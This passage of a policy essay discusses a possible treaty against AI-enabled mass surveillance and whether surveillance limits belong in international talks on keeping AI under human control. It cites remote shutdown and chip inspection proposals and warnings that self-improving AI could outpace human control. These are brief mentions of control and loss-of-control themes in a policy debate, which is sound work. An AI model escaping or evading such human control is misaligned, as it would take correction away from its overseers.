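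A treaty among willing states would help people in those states, which is reason enough for rights campaigners to want one. It might do little for people whose governments are keen on surveillance. If the only members were governments that had already decided against face recognition, the treaty would mainly make it harder for their successors to change course. That would still give some protection against lock-in, because a leader who wanted to bring back face recognition would first have to publicly break or leave the treaty.

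Members could make joining more attractive by keeping some benefits for themselves. For instance, they could share police face images only with countries that followed the treaty's rules, or sell advanced police software only to members. They would have to apply the same conditions to the United States as to China, which might be the hardest part for Britain.

The ban on targeting beliefs and identity could be a separate agreement open to every country. The two agreements would be compatible, since a member of the stricter treaty could also sign the broader one. The main danger is that a government under pressure over its cameras would sign only the broader, easier agreement and claim to have dealt with the problem. Campaigners could limit this risk by using different names for the two agreements and never describing the broader one as a ban on mass surveillance.

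### Should surveillance join the talks on losing control?

Governments are currently more interested in the danger of losing control of AI than in surveillance. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for global action and warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". If countries negotiate about keeping AI under human control, campaigners might want to add a clause on surveillance.

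Experts who discuss red lines disagree on whether they should cover surveillance. It was not one of the six areas of risk on which the Global Call's workshops converged. An earlier meeting in London on AI and the rule of law brought together over 140 leaders and experts, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Schwab and colleagues report that participants there identified seven areas that needed red lines, including human rights and justice. Most of the existing surveillance bans in the researchers' sample fit into that area but into none of the workshops' six.

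A treaty on controlling AI could easily leave police cameras unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict the training of the most advanced systems and some related research, but explicitly exempt safe AI built for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Face recognition is also built for a particular application, so police worldwide could use it without breaking the treaty unless negotiators decided it was unsafe.

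Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding a subject to a negotiation can create room for a deal where none existed, but can also shrink or remove room that was already there. Adding a subject helps when each side cares most about a different one, because both can then give up something they value less.

The best evidence that issue linkage works comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade made agreement substantially more likely. But those offers gave the other side something it wanted, whereas the Chinese government would accept a limit on police surveillance only in exchange for something else. Poast's result therefore supports offering China access to advanced chips more than it supports adding a surveillance clause with nothing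 in return. Amodei's proposed coalition would offer chips only after China had changed.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, noted that the United States criticised Iran and North Korea over human rights but typically left the issue out of nuclear talks. Thomas Pickering, a veteran American ambassador, disagreed with this approach, arguing that discussing more subjects with Iran would create more possibilities for a deal.

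The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 supports Pickering's position. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and Western governments obtained promises on human rights in the same document. The promises were not legally binding, and Soviet police arrested many of the dissidents who tried to monitor compliance. But the dissidents could quote a text that their own government had signed and published. China may also want something from the West today, such as chips or a larger say in how the world governs AI.

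If China walked out of the talks over a surveillance clause, the world could lose an agreement to keep AI under human control, and people in Xinjiang would be no better off. Negotiators under pressure to finish might also trade the clause away at the last minute. A full ban on mass surveillance therefore probably does not belong in the first such agreement. If China offered to discuss a ban in return for something else, the case for leaving it out would be much weaker.

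One surveillance rule does belong in a treaty on dangerous AI, because the treaty would create powers that somebody could abuse. 80,000 Hours imagines shared institutions that monitor where people are developing advanced AI, combined with technology to shut down dangerous systems remotely. The treaty should therefore say that inspectors may examine chips and datacentres but not the private messages of people who use them. China would have its own reason to support that rule, since it would not want foreign inspectors reading Chinese messages.

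### Strengthening the agencies that campaigners want to restrain

Better wording can't settle every dispute between the two agendas, because some proposed defences against a permanent dictatorship would give more power to the police, armies and intelligence agencies of democracies, and rights campaigners want those bodies to have less.

Amodei wants democracies to use AI to outmatch autocracies and weaken them from within. NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their militaries in 2023, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a large part of this could count as work against permanent totalitarianism. By that standard, a bigger budget for British intelligence might look like progress, but a campaigner who has spent years trying to limit what British intelligence may collect could see it as the problem.

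Many of the other proposals suit both agendas. Encryption protects a dissident in Beijing and a journalist in London. Independent courts protect people from illegal searches and make it harder for a leader to stay in office illegally. Chip controls do not require surveillance of the public, although Chinese officials object to them for other reasons. The agendas conflict over giving agencies more powerful surveillance tools.

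Amodei compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He proposes that democracies first set limits at home, then use them as a precedent for an international taboo. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He wants close scrutiny of autonomous weapons, perhaps by courts or legislatures as well as the executive, so that a handful of people cannot run an army of drones by themselves.

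If the United States banned AI surveillance of its own population, it would have a serious answer to the charge of hypocrisy, and its diplomats would find it much easier to ask other countries to do the same. The ban would also reduce the risk of lock-in at home.

But so far the agencies have received the tools before the limits. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contract limits, and Congress has not passed the kind of law Amodei wants. A company could wait for the law before supplying the agencies. Amodei would reply that China would not wait, and that a democracy without these tools might be unable to defend itself. That may be right, but his plan then depends on governments accepting limits after they already have the tools they wanted.

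His test is also hard to apply to ordinary police work. Big Brother Watch would say that a van in Nottingham makes Britain more like China, while the Home Office would say that Britain has courts, published rules and a planned watchdog. The test works well for extreme cases, such as an AI that lists everyone who dislikes the president, but most disputes in democracies are about milder forms of surveillance.

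Limits on surveillance "at home" also leave foreigners unprotected. Two allied governments could each obey a domestic ban, spy on the other's population and exchange the results. An agreement could prevent this by forbidding its members to obtain from an ally what they may not collect themselves. It could also require independent approval before an agency intercepts foreigners' messages in bulk, as the European Court of Human Rights required of Britain. An intelligence service could still watch the Chinese army under those rules.

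A harder case would remain if an American agency wanted to weaken the Chinese government from within by recruiting officials who secretly oppose it. An AI could read millions of intercepted messages and pick out people who seem disillusioned. Someone worried about lock-in might see this as one of the few ways to help end a dictatorship that nobody can vote out. But the agency would be using AI to identify people for their political opinions, which the fourth draft clause forbids.

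If negotiators allowed AI surveillance searches for a good cause, China could claim the same exception for finding foreign spies, and would have some evidence that they exist. If negotiators banned the searches, democracies would give up a tool that Amodei thinks they may need. Requiring a judge to approve each search would prevent some abuses, but the judge would still need to know whether the treaty allowed such searches.
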